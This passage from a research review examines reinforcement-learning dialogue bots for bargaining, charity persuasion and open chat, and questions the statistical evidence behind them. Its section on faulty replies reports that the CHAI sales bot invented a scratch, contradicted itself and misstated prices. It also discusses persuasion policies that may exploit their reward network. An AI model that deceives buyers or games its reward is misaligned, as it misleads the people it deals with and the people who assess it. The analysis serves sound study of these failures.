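A statistical test found that the bots differed on all four ratings (p below 0.01), but this kind of test doesn't show which bots differ from each other. A rough calculation from the published standard deviations puts the gap between CHAI and GPT-2 at nearly four standard errors for coherence, more than three for human-likeness, about two for staying on topic and only one for fluency. This pattern makes sense, because both bots use the same model to write their sentences. People noticed the difference in how well those sentences, and especially the prices in them, fitted the conversation.

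The study is less informative about how CHAI compares with the retrieval agents. Verma and colleagues chose the utility agent because it pursues the same goal as CHAI, but it had closed the fewest sales of the three retrieval agents in the simulation, and people had already found it stubborn. The comparison shows that CHAI is more pleasant to deal with than an agent people already found annoying. It leaves open how CHAI would compare with the hybrid agent, which people had rated much higher.

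The ratings also don't measure how well CHAI sells. The researchers say they measured the agreed price and whether the negotiation succeeded, but neither the paper nor the project's website reports either result. The only public evidence is six sample conversations, in which the last price proposed ranges from 40% to 97% of the list price and averages 66%. In simulation, CHAI-prop sold at an average of 80% of the list price. Six hand-picked conversations can't establish an average, but they give no sign that people paid CHAI as much as the simulated buyers did.

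The evidence that CHAI gets better deals comes from simulated buyers, and the evidence that people like talking to it from 16 volunteers. The researchers recorded 32 conversations per bot and could have estimated revenue from them without running more. If outcomes varied as much as in simulation, the standard error would have been about 0.06, small enough to detect a gap between CHAI and GPT-2 as large as the simulated one.

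### Choosing what to say to a donor

*Counterfactual Reasoning Using Predicted Latent Personality Dimensions for Optimizing Persuasion Outcome* (Zeng, Legaspi and colleagues, 2024) applies a related design to charity appeals. Its Q-function picks the persuader's next utterance from 100 candidates. The candidates are sentences that human persuaders had used, so no language model generates them.

The sentences come from PersuasionForGood, a collection of 1,017 online conversations in which one participant tries to persuade another to donate to the charity Save the Children. Of the people approached, 545 donated. The dataset also records their scores on the Big Five personality traits. The researchers removed conversations with donations above $20, which left 997.

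BERT first converts every utterance into a vector of 768 numbers. The donor's latest utterance is the state, and the persuader's reply is the action. A second network estimates the donor's personality from the latest exchange. A third takes the state, the reply, the estimated personality and random noise, and predicts the vector for the donor's next utterance, so in effect it simulates the donor.

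The researchers then made 100 alternative versions of the dataset by replacing the persuaders' utterances with others drawn at random from the recordings and using the third network to supply the donors' reactions. They trained the Q-function, a dueling double deep Q-network, on these versions. It estimates the value of the state separately from the advantage of each action, and it reduces overestimation by using one network to choose the next action and another to score it. The reward is zero until the end of the conversation, when a separate network predicts the donation from the complete dialogue.

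The system selects replies greedily at every turn. Predicted donations in the resulting conversations totaled $506.82 when the Q-function updated once per dialogue and $496.15 when it updated once per turn, compared with the $477.62 that people gave in the recorded conversations. If the totals cover all 997 conversations, the larger gain is about three cents per conversation. Without the personality estimates, the predicted totals were $453.02 and $441.11, both below the actual total.

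The predicted donations are weak evidence of better persuasion, because the network that predicts them also supplied the reward during training. A Q-function that learns to exploit the network's mistakes will look successful. The main comparison is also between predicted donations and real ones, so if the predictions are too high on average, the system will seem more persuasive than it is.

An earlier stage of the same experiment supports this concern. Zeng and colleagues tried three ways of drawing replacement utterances, and for two of them the predicted total was mostly above the real one before the Q-function had chosen anything. One of these two methods sometimes puts a greeting in the middle or at the end of a conversation. A prediction above the real total of $477.62 is therefore weak evidence that the replies are good. The difference of about $54 between the versions with and without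 personality estimates is more informative because both totals are predictions, but it applies only to the simulated donors.

Two later papers continue this line of work. *Causal Discovery and Counterfactual Reasoning to Optimize Persuasive Dialogue Policies* (2025) replaces the random draws with draws guided by a graph of which persuasion strategies influence which responses, and again reports predicted donations above $477.62. *Generative Framework for Personalized Persuasion* (2025) uses the same 1,017 dialogues and leaves an interface for real conversations outside its scope. None of these results shows that people donated more because a Q-function chose the replies.

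### Using a critic to evaluate a system

A critic can also estimate how well a finished dialogue system would do, even if the critic doesn't help choose that system's replies. *Dialogue Evaluation with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Lubis, Geishauser and colleagues, 2022) tried this on MultiWOZ, a collection of conversations in which one person plays a booking assistant and another looks for things like hotels and restaurants.

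The usual automatic test on this dataset takes the users' lines from the recordings and has the system under test write the assistant's lines. Rules then check whether the system gave all the information the user wanted. But the recorded users were replying to a human assistant, so their lines may not fit what the system wrote. For example, a user might say "yes, book it" because the human assistant had just suggested a hotel. If the system asked about the price range instead, the conversation no longer makes sense, but the rules can still count it as a success.

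The critic avoids most of this mismatch by keeping the recorded history and changing one reply at a time. Its training target is

r(s, a) + γ · Q̄(s′, π(s′))

where π(s′) is the reply that the system under test would give at the next recorded turn. There is no max, because the aim is to value this particular system rather than find the best possible one. The reward is 1 for a successful conversation and 0 otherwise, and the system's overall score is the critic's average value at the start of the test conversations. For caution, the critic makes several estimates with different parts of the network randomly switched off and keeps the lowest.

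Lubis and colleagues compared the critic with the usual test, a simulated user, and paid workers who held 400 conversations with each of four systems.

| System | Success by the usual test | Critic's score | Success with simulated user | Success with people | Rating by people, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AuGPT, based on GPT-2 | 67.2% | 52.45 | 83.3% | 90.75% | 4.34 |
| LAVA+PLAS, trained with a critic | 73.4% | 51.76 | 45.3% | 63.0% | 3.34 |
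| LAVA_kl, trained on the usual test's score | 94.8% | 48.95 | 40.0% | 63.25% | 3.44 |
| HDSA, which predicts dialogue acts first | 74.5% | 49.00 | 25.9% | 55.25% | 3.09 |

The usual test gave a misleading ranking of the systems. LAVA_kl scored 94.8% on it, above the 82.3% of the human assistants in the recordings, but succeeded with only 63.25% of real users. Across the four systems, the test's success rate had a correlation of −0.46 with success among real users, compared with 0.755 for the critic and 0.991 for the simulated user.

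The simulator was therefore the best guide in this study, followed by the critic and then the usual test. Lubis and colleagues argue that a critic is still useful because it takes less time to run and doesn't require a new simulator for each dataset. Their evidence for the critic is limited, though. With only four systems, a correlation at least as strong as 0.755, in either direction, would arise by chance about a quarter of the time. The critic also rated LAVA+PLAS almost level with AuGPT, although people had far more success with AuGPT.

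A simulated user probably works better for bookings than for bargaining. Someone looking for a cheap hotel has a definite list of requirements that a program can check. A buyer's willingness to pay more depends on patience and annoyance, which the simulated partners used by He and colleagues and by Lewis and colleagues failed to capture. For a bot like CHAI, a critic trained for evaluation could therefore be a useful addition to tests with simulated users. Its target would average the values of the 25 candidate replies at the next turn, weighting each by the probability that softmax selection chooses it.

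The critic used for evaluation should be separate from the Q-function that chooses the replies, and preferably trained on different conversations. Otherwise, it will tend to share the errors that caused the bot to overrate a reply. The critic can also use information that the bot lacks, because it doesn't run during the conversation. Lubis and colleagues, for example, give their critic the user's goal. In the Craigslist data, the equivalent is the buyer's private target price. Giving the critic this price would remove much of the noise that makes the final price a poor measure of individual replies.

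A critic trained on human sellers' conversations would have to extrapolate to predict how buyers react to a bot as insistent as the utility agent. Only tests with people can show whether its estimates are correct.

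## Results in open-ended conversation

The main studies of open-ended conversation measured success by users' scores, paid raters' judgements, the length of the conversation or the sentiment of the user's replies. A bot can do well on one of these measures and badly on another, so the results are harder to interpret than CHAI's revenue.

### How MILABOT learned to choose

*A Deep Reinforcement Learning Chatbot* (Serban, Sankar and colleagues, 2017) describes MILABOT, which a Montreal team entered in the Alexa Prize, Amazon's competition for chatbots that talk with the public. MILABOT gets its candidate replies from 22 response models instead of a single language model. Some fill in templates or look up facts, others retrieve sentences from sources such as Reddit and newspaper comments, and one writes questions word by word. MILABOT sends a few priority replies, such as the answer to "What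 is your name?", without scoring them. Otherwise, a network scores the candidates using 1,458 features of the dialogue and the reply.

The researchers first trained this network as a one-step scorer, using nearly 200,000 crowd-worker ratings, from 1 to 5, to predict how appropriate a reply was. Four other versions started from this network. One learned to predict the score users give at the end of a conversation. Two used a policy-gradient method, which makes recorded replies more or less likely depending on how well their conversations went. The last used Q-learning.

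For Q-learning, the researchers built a simulator from recorded conversations, so training required no new ones. The simulator reduces each user message to a dialogue act (one of ten, such as a greeting or a request), a sentiment (negative, neutral or positive) and whether the message is generic, which gives 60 possible states. At each step, it picks a random recorded conversation that matches the current state instead of writing a user message, and the policy chooses a reply. The reward is the one-step scorer's grade for that reply, from −2 to 2. Small networks then predict the state for the next step.

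Successive steps can therefore come from a conversation about pet rabbits and one about *Star Wars*. The policy can learn that a poor reply tends to provoke an irritated message, but it can't learn to develop a topic over several turns. Later turns also had little weight, because Serban and colleagues tried discount factors of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, and even at 0.5 a reward three turns away counts for only an eighth of its value. To limit overfitting, they retrained only the 25 weights in the last layer of the one-step scorer.

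In offline tests, the Q-function did no better than the one-step scorer. Its choices had an average crowd rating of 2.64, compared with 2.63 for the one-step scorer's. In the simulator, it earned −6.54 per conversation, compared with −6.46. The rewards are the one-step scorer's own grades, so that scorer was bound to do best at each step, but a policy that planned well should have been able to earn more over a whole conversation.

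The Q-function often replaced generic template replies with facts, newspaper comments or new questions. Serban and colleagues call this strategy risk-tolerant, because a specific reply is more engaging than a generic one if it fits but can derail the conversation if it doesn't.

### Three tests with Alexa users

In the first live test, which began in late July 2017, the system assigned users at random to one of six policies. The researchers excluded returning users, which left about 200 scores per policy.

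| Selection policy | Average user score, out of 5 | Turns per conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule: a factual answer if there is one, otherwise a template reply | 2.86 | 31.8 |
| One-step scorer | 2.80 | 34.9 |
| Trained to predict the user's final score | 2.74 | 27.8 |
| Policy gradient on users' scores | 2.86 | 37.5 |
| Policy gradient on predicted scores | 2.84 | 34.6 |
| Q-learning in the simulator | 3.15 | 30.3 |

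The average for all teams in the semi-finals was 2.92, and the finalists averaged 3.31.

Serban and colleagues report that Q-learning was significantly better than every other policy. Its lead over the one-step scorer is about 2.4 standard errors, which is fairly strong evidence. Its lead over the fixed rule is only about 1.9 standard errors and would not be significant after correcting for five comparisons.

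Two further tests in August compared Q-learning only with the policy gradient on users' scores. Q-learning scored 2.92 against 3.06 in one and 3.06 against 3.03 in the other, and neither difference was significant. The researchers suggest that as the summer holidays ended, fewer children used the bot, and adults had less patience with risky replies. A simpler explanation is that the two policies were about equally good. Pooling the three tests, weighted by precision, gives a difference of −0.01, with a 95% interval of about ±0.13.

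The later tests did not include the one-step scorer, so the evidence that Q-learning beats it with real users comes from a single test that lasted just over a week. Other choices, such as the opening question, may have mattered about as much as the selection policy. The bot's two best policies averaged 3.17 when it opened with a question about animals, food or films, and 2.91 when it opened with one about news or politics.

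Estimates from recorded conversations had not predicted the live results. To make the estimates, Serban and colleagues reweighted the conversations by how likely each policy was to choose the same replies. The policy trained by policy gradient on users' scores had the highest estimate, 2.45. The policy trained to predict the final score had an estimate of 0.94, below the lowest possible score of 1. In live conversations, users gave the two policies 2.86 and 2.74 respectively. The researchers acknowledge that the estimate is biased and that they had trained the policy-gradient version to maximise it.

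### The Google Assistant animal bot

Cohen and colleagues tested their bot in a Google Assistant feature about animals. A conversation starts when a user asks, for example, what a lion sounds like. The bot plays the sound and may add a fact, a quiz or an offer to hear another animal. It builds each response from several short utterances, and the content providers supply new candidates after each one. The Q-function therefore also has to account for what the bot will add later in the same response.

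The rewards are scores from the raters who produced the 20,000 training conversations, on a scale from −3 to 7 with no zero. Raters gave negative scores to utterances that ignored a question, didn't fit the conversation or repeated something, and positive scores to those that fitted well. The existing selector was a supervised model that predicted each candidate's rating, so it didn't account for later turns.

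Cohen and colleagues compared it with eight versions of a Q-function. Some computed their training targets from the logged candidates, and others from an unrestricted search of the embedding space. The versions also differed in the network that encodes the dialogue, the discount factor and whether training included a conservative penalty. Seven used a fixed, pretrained encoder, and for the eighth the researchers trained the encoder together with the Q-function.

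Raters then held 200 conversations with each version, without knowing which one they were talking to, and rated the whole experience on the same scale. In December 2021 and January 2022, the researchers ran a live test that assigned an equal share of randomly chosen users to each version and to a control, the supervised transformer, which had beaten the supervised recurrent network in an earlier live test. Raters had scored this control at 5.67. The last five columns of the table show changes relative to it.

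| Q-function | Discount factor | Raters' score | Conversation length | Cooperative answers | Refusals | Positive feedback | Negative feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logged candidates, recurrent encoder | 0.95 | 5.17 | +30% | +8% | +112% | +32% | −18% |
| The same with a conservative penalty | 0.9 | 6.48 | +3.6% | −20% | +75% | +42% | −7% |
| Logged candidates, transformer encoder | 0.95 | 5.71 | +23% | −6.8% | +178% | +9.7% | +8.6% |
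| The same with a conservative penalty | 0.9 | 5.58 | +19% | −0.3% | +125% | +0.4% | −7.7% |
| Unrestricted search, recurrent encoder | 0.9 | 6.04 | +14% | −5.8% | +54% | −20% | +1% |
| Unrestricted search, transformer encoder | 0.9 | 5.86 | +18% | −4% | +120% | +6.8% | −14% |
| The same with a conservative penalty | 0.9 | 5.46 | +8.9% | −4.3% | +130% | +5.8% | +15% |
| Logged candidates, encoder trained with the Q-function | 0.8 | 6.53 | −0.7% | −8% | +41% | −6% | +27% |

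Cooperative answers and refusals are users' responses when the bot asks them something, such as whether they want to hear about cheetahs. Positive feedback means phrases like "thank you", and negative feedback means phrases like "stop" or "shut up".

The version that raters liked least had the longest conversations, the largest rise in cooperative answers and the largest fall in negative feedback. Google then deployed it to all users of the feature. The version that raters liked most had conversations no longer than the control's and did worse than the control on both kinds of feedback.

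The researchers also used DualDICE to try to predict the results from recorded conversations. This method estimates how often a new policy would reach each situation and reply, compared with the old one, and reweights the recorded ratings accordingly. The version that Google deployed was estimated at 5.13, slightly below the supervised recurrent network's 5.28. A team that relied on this estimate, or on its raters, would have rejected the version that did best with users.

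### Why raters and users disagreed

Cohen and colleagues think raters tend to judge each response on its immediate quality. Raters may also keep talking after an awkward moment that would make a user leave, and may not show the extra interest a user would after a good change of subject. The researchers add that the ratings varied widely, so part of the disagreement may be noise.

Noise is unlikely to explain most of the mismatch between raters' scores and live conversation length. If the spreads in the paper are standard deviations, the deployed version scored about 2.2 standard errors below the control, and the raters' favourite scored about 4.6 above it. Across the eight versions, the correlation between raters' scores and live conversation length is −0.82. These calculations treat the conversations as independent, which overstates the evidence if a few raters held many of them.

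The discount factor may be a more specific explanation. The two versions with a factor of 0.95 lengthened conversations by an average of 26.5%, the five with 0.9 by 12.7%, and the one with 0.8 not at all. Raters' average scores were higher for lower factors, at 5.4, 5.9 and 6.5 respectively. Cohen and colleagues noticed this preference and suspect that the low factor made the raters' favourite cautious. It seldom switched animals or changed the type of content, which raters may like but users may find dull.

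A Q-function adds up the ratings of individual utterances, whereas a rater judges the conversation as a whole. Suppose one continuation has six utterances rated 5 each and another has four rated 6.5 each. With a discount factor of 0.95, the longer continuation is worth 26.5 and the shorter one 24.1. With a factor of 0.8, they are worth 18.4 and 19.2. A rater asked for an overall impression may well prefer the shorter one. The deployed version could therefore have maximised its reward correctly and still received a low overall score.

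The versions differed in more than the discount factor, so the pattern doesn't prove that the discount factor caused the longer conversations. The researchers say they chose the factors mainly to keep training stable. The pattern is still the best sign in these studies that looking further ahead changed a bot's behaviour with real users. A direct test would train the same network on the same data with several discount factors, including 0.

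The feedback partly supports the raters' judgment. Their second-favourite version, which scored 6.48, had the largest rise in positive feedback and some reduction in negative feedback, but it hardly lengthened conversations and got 20% fewer cooperative answers. Whether it did worse than the deployed version depends on how much weight one gives to conversation length.

Serban and colleagues found a similar fault in ratings of single replies when they developed MILABOT. Crowd workers often gave high marks to generic replies that would fit almost any conversation. Such a reply may be acceptable once but becomes tiresome with repetition. Before training their scorer, they therefore lowered the top rating from 5 to 4 for the four response models that produced most of these replies. Developers can make such a correction only after someone notices the problem, and a rater who sees only one turn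 can't notice later repetition.

### Choosing among experts

In *A Mixture-of-Expert Approach to RL-based Dialogue Management*, Chow, Tulepbergenov and colleagues (2022) built a bot that uses a Q-function to choose among candidate replies from ten related language models. The base model encodes the dialogue as a vector, draws a random point from a normal distribution that depends on this vector, and decodes the point into a reply. The nine other models, called experts, use the same encoder and decoder, but each has its own distribution. The researchers trained each expert to reply in a particular way, such as by expressing optimism or anger, asking questions or matching the user's mood.

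A classifier scores the sentiment of the user's next message. That score makes up three quarters of the reward, and its improvement over the user's earlier messages makes up the other quarter. In tests, DialoGPT, a language model trained on Reddit conversations, simulated the user for up to five turns. On a scale from −1 to 1, the simulated user's sentiment averaged −0.05 with the base model alone, 0.04 with ordinary Q-learning and 0.09 with conservative Q-learning. It averaged 0.12 with a version trained on conversations generated by a learned model of the user.

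These averages come from 100 conversations per system, enough to show that conservative Q-learning improved on the base model. The comparison also supports keeping the proposer fixed, because sentiment fell to −0.26 when the researchers instead applied reinforcement learning to a transformer's word-by-word output. DialoGPT also assigned those replies about half the probability per word that it assigned to replies from the expert-based bots.

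Gupta and colleagues took over this design and drew five candidates from each of the ten models. They simplified the reward to the sentiment of the next message and asked which offline method trained the best Q-function. Besides standard methods, they tried three that use the experts:

- SAIQL applies implicit Q-learning to the candidates from all the experts.
- FtLE (Follow-the-Leading-Expert) estimates, for each expert, what the conversation would earn if that expert wrote every remaining reply.
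- MoE-VRL estimates the value of choosing each expert now and the best expert at every later turn. Its target takes a max over ten experts instead of over sentences.

The training conversations came from Reddit and film scripts, so the experts had not produced any of the recorded replies. For FtLE and MoE-VRL, the researchers therefore assigned each reply to the expert most likely to have produced it.

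The experiments also tested two ways of scoring candidates. In the model-free version, the Q-function scores each candidate directly. In the model-based version, a learned model predicts the user's next message after each candidate, and the candidate's score is the sentiment of that message plus the discounted value of the resulting state.

### What the one-step comparison says about planning

The table gives average returns over 100 simulated conversations, with standard errors. Its first row shows the best result in each column from the four standard offline methods. Gupta and colleagues also tested a one-step scorer and reported one result per dataset for it. The size of these results indicates that they belong with the model-based results.

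| Method | Reddit, model-free | Reddit, model-based | Films, model-free | Films, model-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best standard offline method | 0.97 ± 0.52 | 4.25 ± 0.12 | −1.32 ± 0.19 | 1.47 ± 0.15 |
| One-step scorer | – | 4.3 ± 0.16 | – | 1.3 ± 0.17 |
| SAIQL | 0.81 ± 0.42 | 4.65 ± 0.06 | −1.34 ± 0.25 | 2.61 ± 0.24 |
| FtLE | 1.14 ± 0.49 | 4.59 ± 0.07 | −0.39 ± 0.24 | 3.51 ± 0.19 |
| MoE-VRL | 0.72 ± 0.47 | 4.46 ± 0.10 | −0.58 ± 0.24 | 3.62 ± 0.17 |

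The one-step scorer did as well as the best standard method, which was implicit Q-learning in both model-based columns. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the standard methods may not have helped with planning at all. They take the expert-based methods' better results as a sign that those methods did plan ahead.

The evidence for that second conclusion is weaker. On the film data, all three expert-based methods beat the one-step scorer by a wide margin. On Reddit, SAIQL's lead is about two standard errors, FtLE's is less than two and MoE-VRL's is less than one. The paper also claims that all three beat the standard methods. With model-free scoring, however, only FtLE did so on both datasets, and its Reddit lead is far too small to distinguish from chance.

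The expert-based methods differ from the one-step scorer in their discount factor, but they also use all the experts during training, while the standard methods use only the base model. An expert-based method might therefore do better because it has learned to score the kinds of reply it later chooses among. Training FtLE or SAIQL with a discount factor of 0 would show how much of the gain comes from planning, but the researchers report no such test.

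Predicting the next message mattered more than the choice of training method. On Reddit, it raised the best standard result from 0.97 to 4.25. This suggests that the model-free Q-functions were poor at estimating even the immediate reward. A developer with such a Q-function would probably gain more by predicting the user's next reaction accurately than by valuing later turns in a more elaborate way.

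The task requires little planning. Each conversation has at most five turns, and every turn has its own reward. A cheerful reply tends to get a cheerful response at once, so a scorer that evaluates only the next message will usually make a good choice. The result therefore doesn't rule out that a Q-function helps in bargaining, where the reward comes only at the end. The result also means that a good score in open conversation is evidence of planning only if the Q-function beats a one-step scorer with the same candidates.

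The returns also look odd, because several averages in the table are above 4. The classifier's scores lie between −1 and 1, so five of them with a discount factor of 0.8 can add up to at most 3.36. The researchers must have used a different scale or left out the discounting. If they simply added up the scores, the maximum would be 5, and SAIQL's 4.65 would mean that the simulated user was delighted at nearly every turn, which few real people would be.

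In a human evaluation, 80 workers gave about 600 ratings of bots trained on Reddit. The workers read the conversations rather than taking part in them, and judged whether the text was comprehensible and whether the conversation was positive in sentiment.

| Method | Fluency, 0 to 1 | Positive sentiment, 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.67 | 0.24 |
| Q-function held close to the base model (KLC) | 0.62 | 0.66 |
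| Implicit Q-learning | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| SAIQL | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| FtLE | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| MoE-VRL | 0.72 | 0.70 |

Every version with a Q-function scored far higher on sentiment than imitation. But only FtLE scored higher than implicit Q-learning, and with about 100 conversations per method, that difference could easily be due to chance. SAIQL had the highest simulated return on Reddit but the lowest sentiment rating of the five Q-functions. The workers did not rate the one-step scorer, so the comparison most relevant to planning was made only in simulation.

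### Longer conversations as a goal

Cohen and colleagues treat longer conversations as a sign of greater engagement, and the 18% fall in negative feedback suggests that the new bot did not simply tire users. To explain the longer conversations, the researchers compared the bot's choices with the control's. The new bot ended 20% more of its turns with a question, used 26% more content providers per conversation and chose 31% more facts. Conversations about animal sounds tend to move to a new animal at every turn, while facts let the bot say more about each animal. When one user turned down an offer, the control went back to sounds, but the new bot asked which animal the user wanted to hear about next, and the user chose one.

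On this view, the 112% rise in refusals is a drawback of asking more questions, and the figures imply that it was a fairly large one. Cohen and colleagues report that the share of questions answered cooperatively fell by 9.5%. Together with the other two changes, this implies that for every 100 answers the control got, about 89 cooperative and 11 refusals, the new bot got about 96 cooperative answers and 23 refusals. Nearly two thirds of the additional answers were therefore refusals.

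The rise in positive feedback may also come mostly from the longer conversations. If the figures are counts per conversation, users thanked the system 32% more often in conversations that were 30% longer, so the rate per turn barely changed. Explicit feedback, positive or negative, was rare compared with other responses, and the paper gives no margins of error for the live results.

Part of the extra length may come from how the bot was built. Ratings for suitable utterances are positive, so each additional one raises the total that the Q-function predicts, whether or not the user needed it. In MILABOT's simulator, by contrast, each extra turn tended to lower the total because the average reward was slightly below zero. The Google bot also ended a conversation when its best candidate scored too low. A Q-function that adds up future ratings produces higher scores than a model that predicts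 one rating, so it would end fewer conversations with the same cutoff. The paper doesn't explain how the researchers set the cutoff for each version.

A user who asks what a lion sounds like may be satisfied after one turn, while another may keep trying because the bot has misunderstood. In MILABOT's first test, the policy with the longest conversations scored 0.29 below Q-learning, whose conversations were among the shortest. Users who had fewer than ten turns with the Q-learning version gave it an average of 3.46, and those who had 40 or more gave it 3.31. The groups are too small to show that shorter conversations are better, but these results don't support using length as a measure of satisfaction.

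A one-step scorer can make conversations longer, so longer conversations are not evidence of planning. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, trained a reward model on labels that a chat app collected automatically from its users' behaviour. The app used the model to reject low-scoring replies from GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters. This made conversations up to 70% longer and raised user retention by more than 30%. Retention is a somewhat better measure than length, because a user has to decide to come back, but people can return out of habit.

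A reward based only on conversation length or retention doesn't distinguish users who stayed because the conversation helped from those who stayed because the bot kept asking questions. Zhu and colleagues combine return visits with other signals for Ash, a mental-health chatbot. This approach at least requires the designer to decide how much a return visit is worth compared with a helpful conversation.

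## Where the chosen replies went wrong

Average ratings and revenues give little idea of what a bot writes. Verma and colleagues print six of CHAI's conversations with people, and Gupta and colleagues print about thirty between their bots and the simulated user. Many of the replies are sensible, but others contradict earlier ones, invent facts or ignore the question. The samples are too small to show how often this happens. They give some clues about the causes, although both papers leave out the candidate replies that the bots rejected.

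### What CHAI told its buyers

One buyer asked whether a network router listed at $65 was damaged, and CHAI mentioned a small scratch on the front. Two replies later, it called the router new and in excellent condition and refused to take less than $40. When the buyer brought up the scratch, CHAI denied there was one, and in its next reply it lowered its price to $35.

The listing described the router as "As New", so CHAI had probably invented the scratch. Its denial of the scratch contradicts the conversation but agrees with the listing, so anyone checking replies needs to judge truth and consistency separately.

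Another listing offered two phone batteries, one new and one used, for $10. CHAI described both as used. When the buyer asked how much life the used one had, CHAI answered "$9". It then lowered its price to $6 and raised it to $7 in the next reply. When the buyer pointed out that $7 was higher, CHAI answered "No" and went back to about $6. It eventually sold the batteries for $4.

In a conversation about a couch and love seat listed at $80, CHAI said in one reply that it had owned them "for a few years" and in the next that they were "brand new". The buyer asked twice what they had originally cost. CHAI first gave its asking price of $66, then claimed to have paid $65, and confirmed that it wanted more than it had paid. It closed the deal at $40 by adding two chairs that the listing doesn't mention.

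Some of this invention comes from the training data. The workers who played sellers in the Craigslist recordings didn't own the items, so when a buyer asked something that the listing and photos didn't answer, they had to make something up or avoid the question. Some also bargained over extras. A language model that imitates these sellers well will do the same, for example by inventing a scratch or offering two chairs.

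### A question that CHAI got right

The duplex listing stated that the tenant pays for utilities. When a buyer asked how much they cost per month, CHAI correctly replied that the rent did not include them. GPT-2 without a Q-function told its buyer that the rent did include them. The retrieval agent answered the same question with "yes they are".

This comparison makes CHAI look more truthful than GPT-2, but it is weak evidence that the Q-function was responsible. Both bots use the same model to write sentences. If that model gets the utilities right half the time, a bot that sends a random candidate will be right and GPT-2 wrong in a quarter of such comparisons. CHAI's reward also didn't favour the correct answer. The buyer immediately used that answer to ask for a discount, so a false one might have sold the lease for more.

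CHAI's advantage is clearer in the other printed conversations, where GPT-2 alone made much worse mistakes. It accepted $80 a month for an apartment listed at $3,795, and asked $2,800 for one listed at $979. CHAI made no offers like these, though that may be due more to the rule that limits its prices than to the Q-function.

### Repetition and crude replies in open conversation

In one of Gupta and colleagues' samples, the bot trained with FtLE asks the simulated user to name a favourite cake shop in Paris. The user asks about potato soup instead, and the bot repeats its question. In another conversation, the same bot says its commute takes an hour and 15 minutes, then later twice gives it as "an hour and 8.5 hours". When asked to recommend some albums, the MoE-VRL bot sends only a smiley.

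The FtLE bot still had the highest fluency rating from human workers. That rating penalised only gibberish, so repeating a question in good English didn't lower it.

Some replies were crude as well as irrelevant. In a conversation about dating, the simulated user made a remark about rape and then complained that untrustworthy women had ruined years of its life. The MoE-VRL bot answered that anyone who wants a real relationship should "go get laid". In a conversation with the SAIQL bot, the user described being turned down for being black, and the bot called itself "definitely bordering on racist". DialoGPT generated the simulated user's hostile remarks, but anyone running a public chatbot has to expect similar messages from people.

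These three bots choose among replies from the same ten language models, and their printed conversations start from the same user messages, so comparing them gives some indirect evidence about the candidates. When the user asked whether the bot's commute was long and tedious, none of the bots answered the question. One called the commute a good reason to get a good job, another a good reason to get a bike, and the third a good way to get to work. If one candidate in 20 had been a proper answer, each bot's 50 candidates would have included at least one 92% of the time. Either proper answers were rarer than that, or three differently trained Q-functions all failed to pick one.

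The conversations about race and women both began when the user wrote "Yeah I feel you" and the bot answered that it was 28 and had never been in a relationship. The FtLE bot answered the same message with an odd remark about being 19, and the user wished it good luck with its studies. The models could therefore produce a less risky reply, though the other two bots may not have had one among their candidates that time.

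### What the transcripts establish

The proposer alone is to blame for a faulty reply only if no better candidate was available. Serban and colleagues print all the candidates for two of MILABOT's turns, so readers can check this. The candidates come from templates and retrieval as well as language models. When a user mentioned having two rabbits, perhaps three of the 12 candidates were reasonable, including a fact about the names for male and female rabbits. Others included "bye doggie" and a question about love at first sight. When a user named *Star Wars* as a favourite movie, perhaps two of 13 were reasonable. A random choice would usually have failed on both turns, but a good scorer could have succeeded.

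Without such lists, only part of the explanation for each fault is certain.

| Fault | Established | Only plausible |
|---|---|---|
| Couch "originally" cost $65 | GPT-2 left a blank, and the price sampler filled it with an asking price | A better sentence was available |
| Batteries go from $6 to $7 | GPT-2 wrote the sentence without knowing the price | All five sampled prices were above $6 |
| Floor of $40, then $35 | The reward favours taking $35 over risking the sale | Neither network had the $40 in its input |
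| Router scratched, then not scratched | The reward ignores contradictions | No consistent candidate, a wrong score or an unlucky draw |
| Two extra chairs | The promise doesn't lower the reward | GPT-2 was imitating sellers who offered extras |
| Repeated question about cake shops | The reward measures only the user's sentiment | The model trained to ask questions proposed it again |
| Crude replies about women | The reward doesn't penalise crudeness | They came from the model trained to express anger |

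The $65 is the clearest case of harm from sampling prices and sentences separately. GPT-2 wrote a sentence about what the seller had once paid, but the system filled every blank with a possible asking price. A perfect Q-function could have rejected the sentence, but any of the five prices would have made it true only by luck.

The $7 price for the batteries has a similar cause. CHAI's price rule never goes above the previous offer, so it can't produce $7 after an offer of $6, but it can if the program was still using the earlier $9. In that case, there was a 68% chance that all five prices would round to $7 or more, so the bot probably couldn't have repeated its $6 offer. The router's listing said the price was firm, but CHAI asked for $52 in its first reply. When five prices are drawn from 70% to 100% of $65, there is only a 12% chance that any of them rounds to $65, so the sampler would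 usually have kept CHAI from holding to the firm price.

These explanations rely on the published description of the system, which doesn't account for everything in the transcripts. In five places, CHAI's price matches the buyer's latest offer to the dollar. CHAI lowered its price for the couch from $65 to the buyer's $40, well below the 70% limit, and its price for a bike from $180 to the buyer's $160, which five random draws would include only 9% of the time. The bot in the study probably had some way of proposing the buyer's price that the paper leaves out.

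The mistake was announcing a $40 floor that the bot would almost always have good reason to abandon. Breaking the floor may not have been an error. The router earns a reward of 5.38 at $35, compared with 6.15 at $40. Since a refusal carries a penalty of 20, holding out for $40 is worthwhile only if the buyer is more than 97% likely to give in. Human sellers also bluff like this.

Softmax selection often picks a candidate other than the highest-scored one, so it could have contributed to any of CHAI's faults, but the transcripts can't show whether it caused any particular fault.

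### Truthfulness and the reward

Verma and colleagues acknowledge that unless the reward includes further terms, "there is no reason for CHAI to be truthful". They expect this to be easier to fix with reinforcement learning than in an ordinary language model, because a reward can penalise falsehood directly, without relying on changes to the training data or other indirect means. They add that designing a good reward can be difficult.

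Their argument is sound, but CHAI's design weakens the effect of a penalty. If all five candidate sentences are false, the bot will send one of them however large the penalty is. The Q-function may also fail to detect falsehoods, because averaging GPT-2's features dilutes the effect of a few words such as "not scratched". Training with a penalty also requires someone to label the recorded replies, and the listing often doesn't show whether a seller's statement was true.

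The penalty must also be large enough to affect softmax selection. Suppose one of the five sentences is true, the other four are false, and their Q-values are otherwise equal. Without a penalty, CHAI sends the true one 20% of the time. A penalty of 1 point, worth a tenth of the list price, raises this to 40%, a penalty of 3 to 83%, and a penalty of 5 to 97%. These figures assume that the Q-function learns the penalty perfectly. Even then, a penalty of 5, which treats one false statement as equivalent to losing half the list price, still lets the bot make a false statement in about 3% of these cases.

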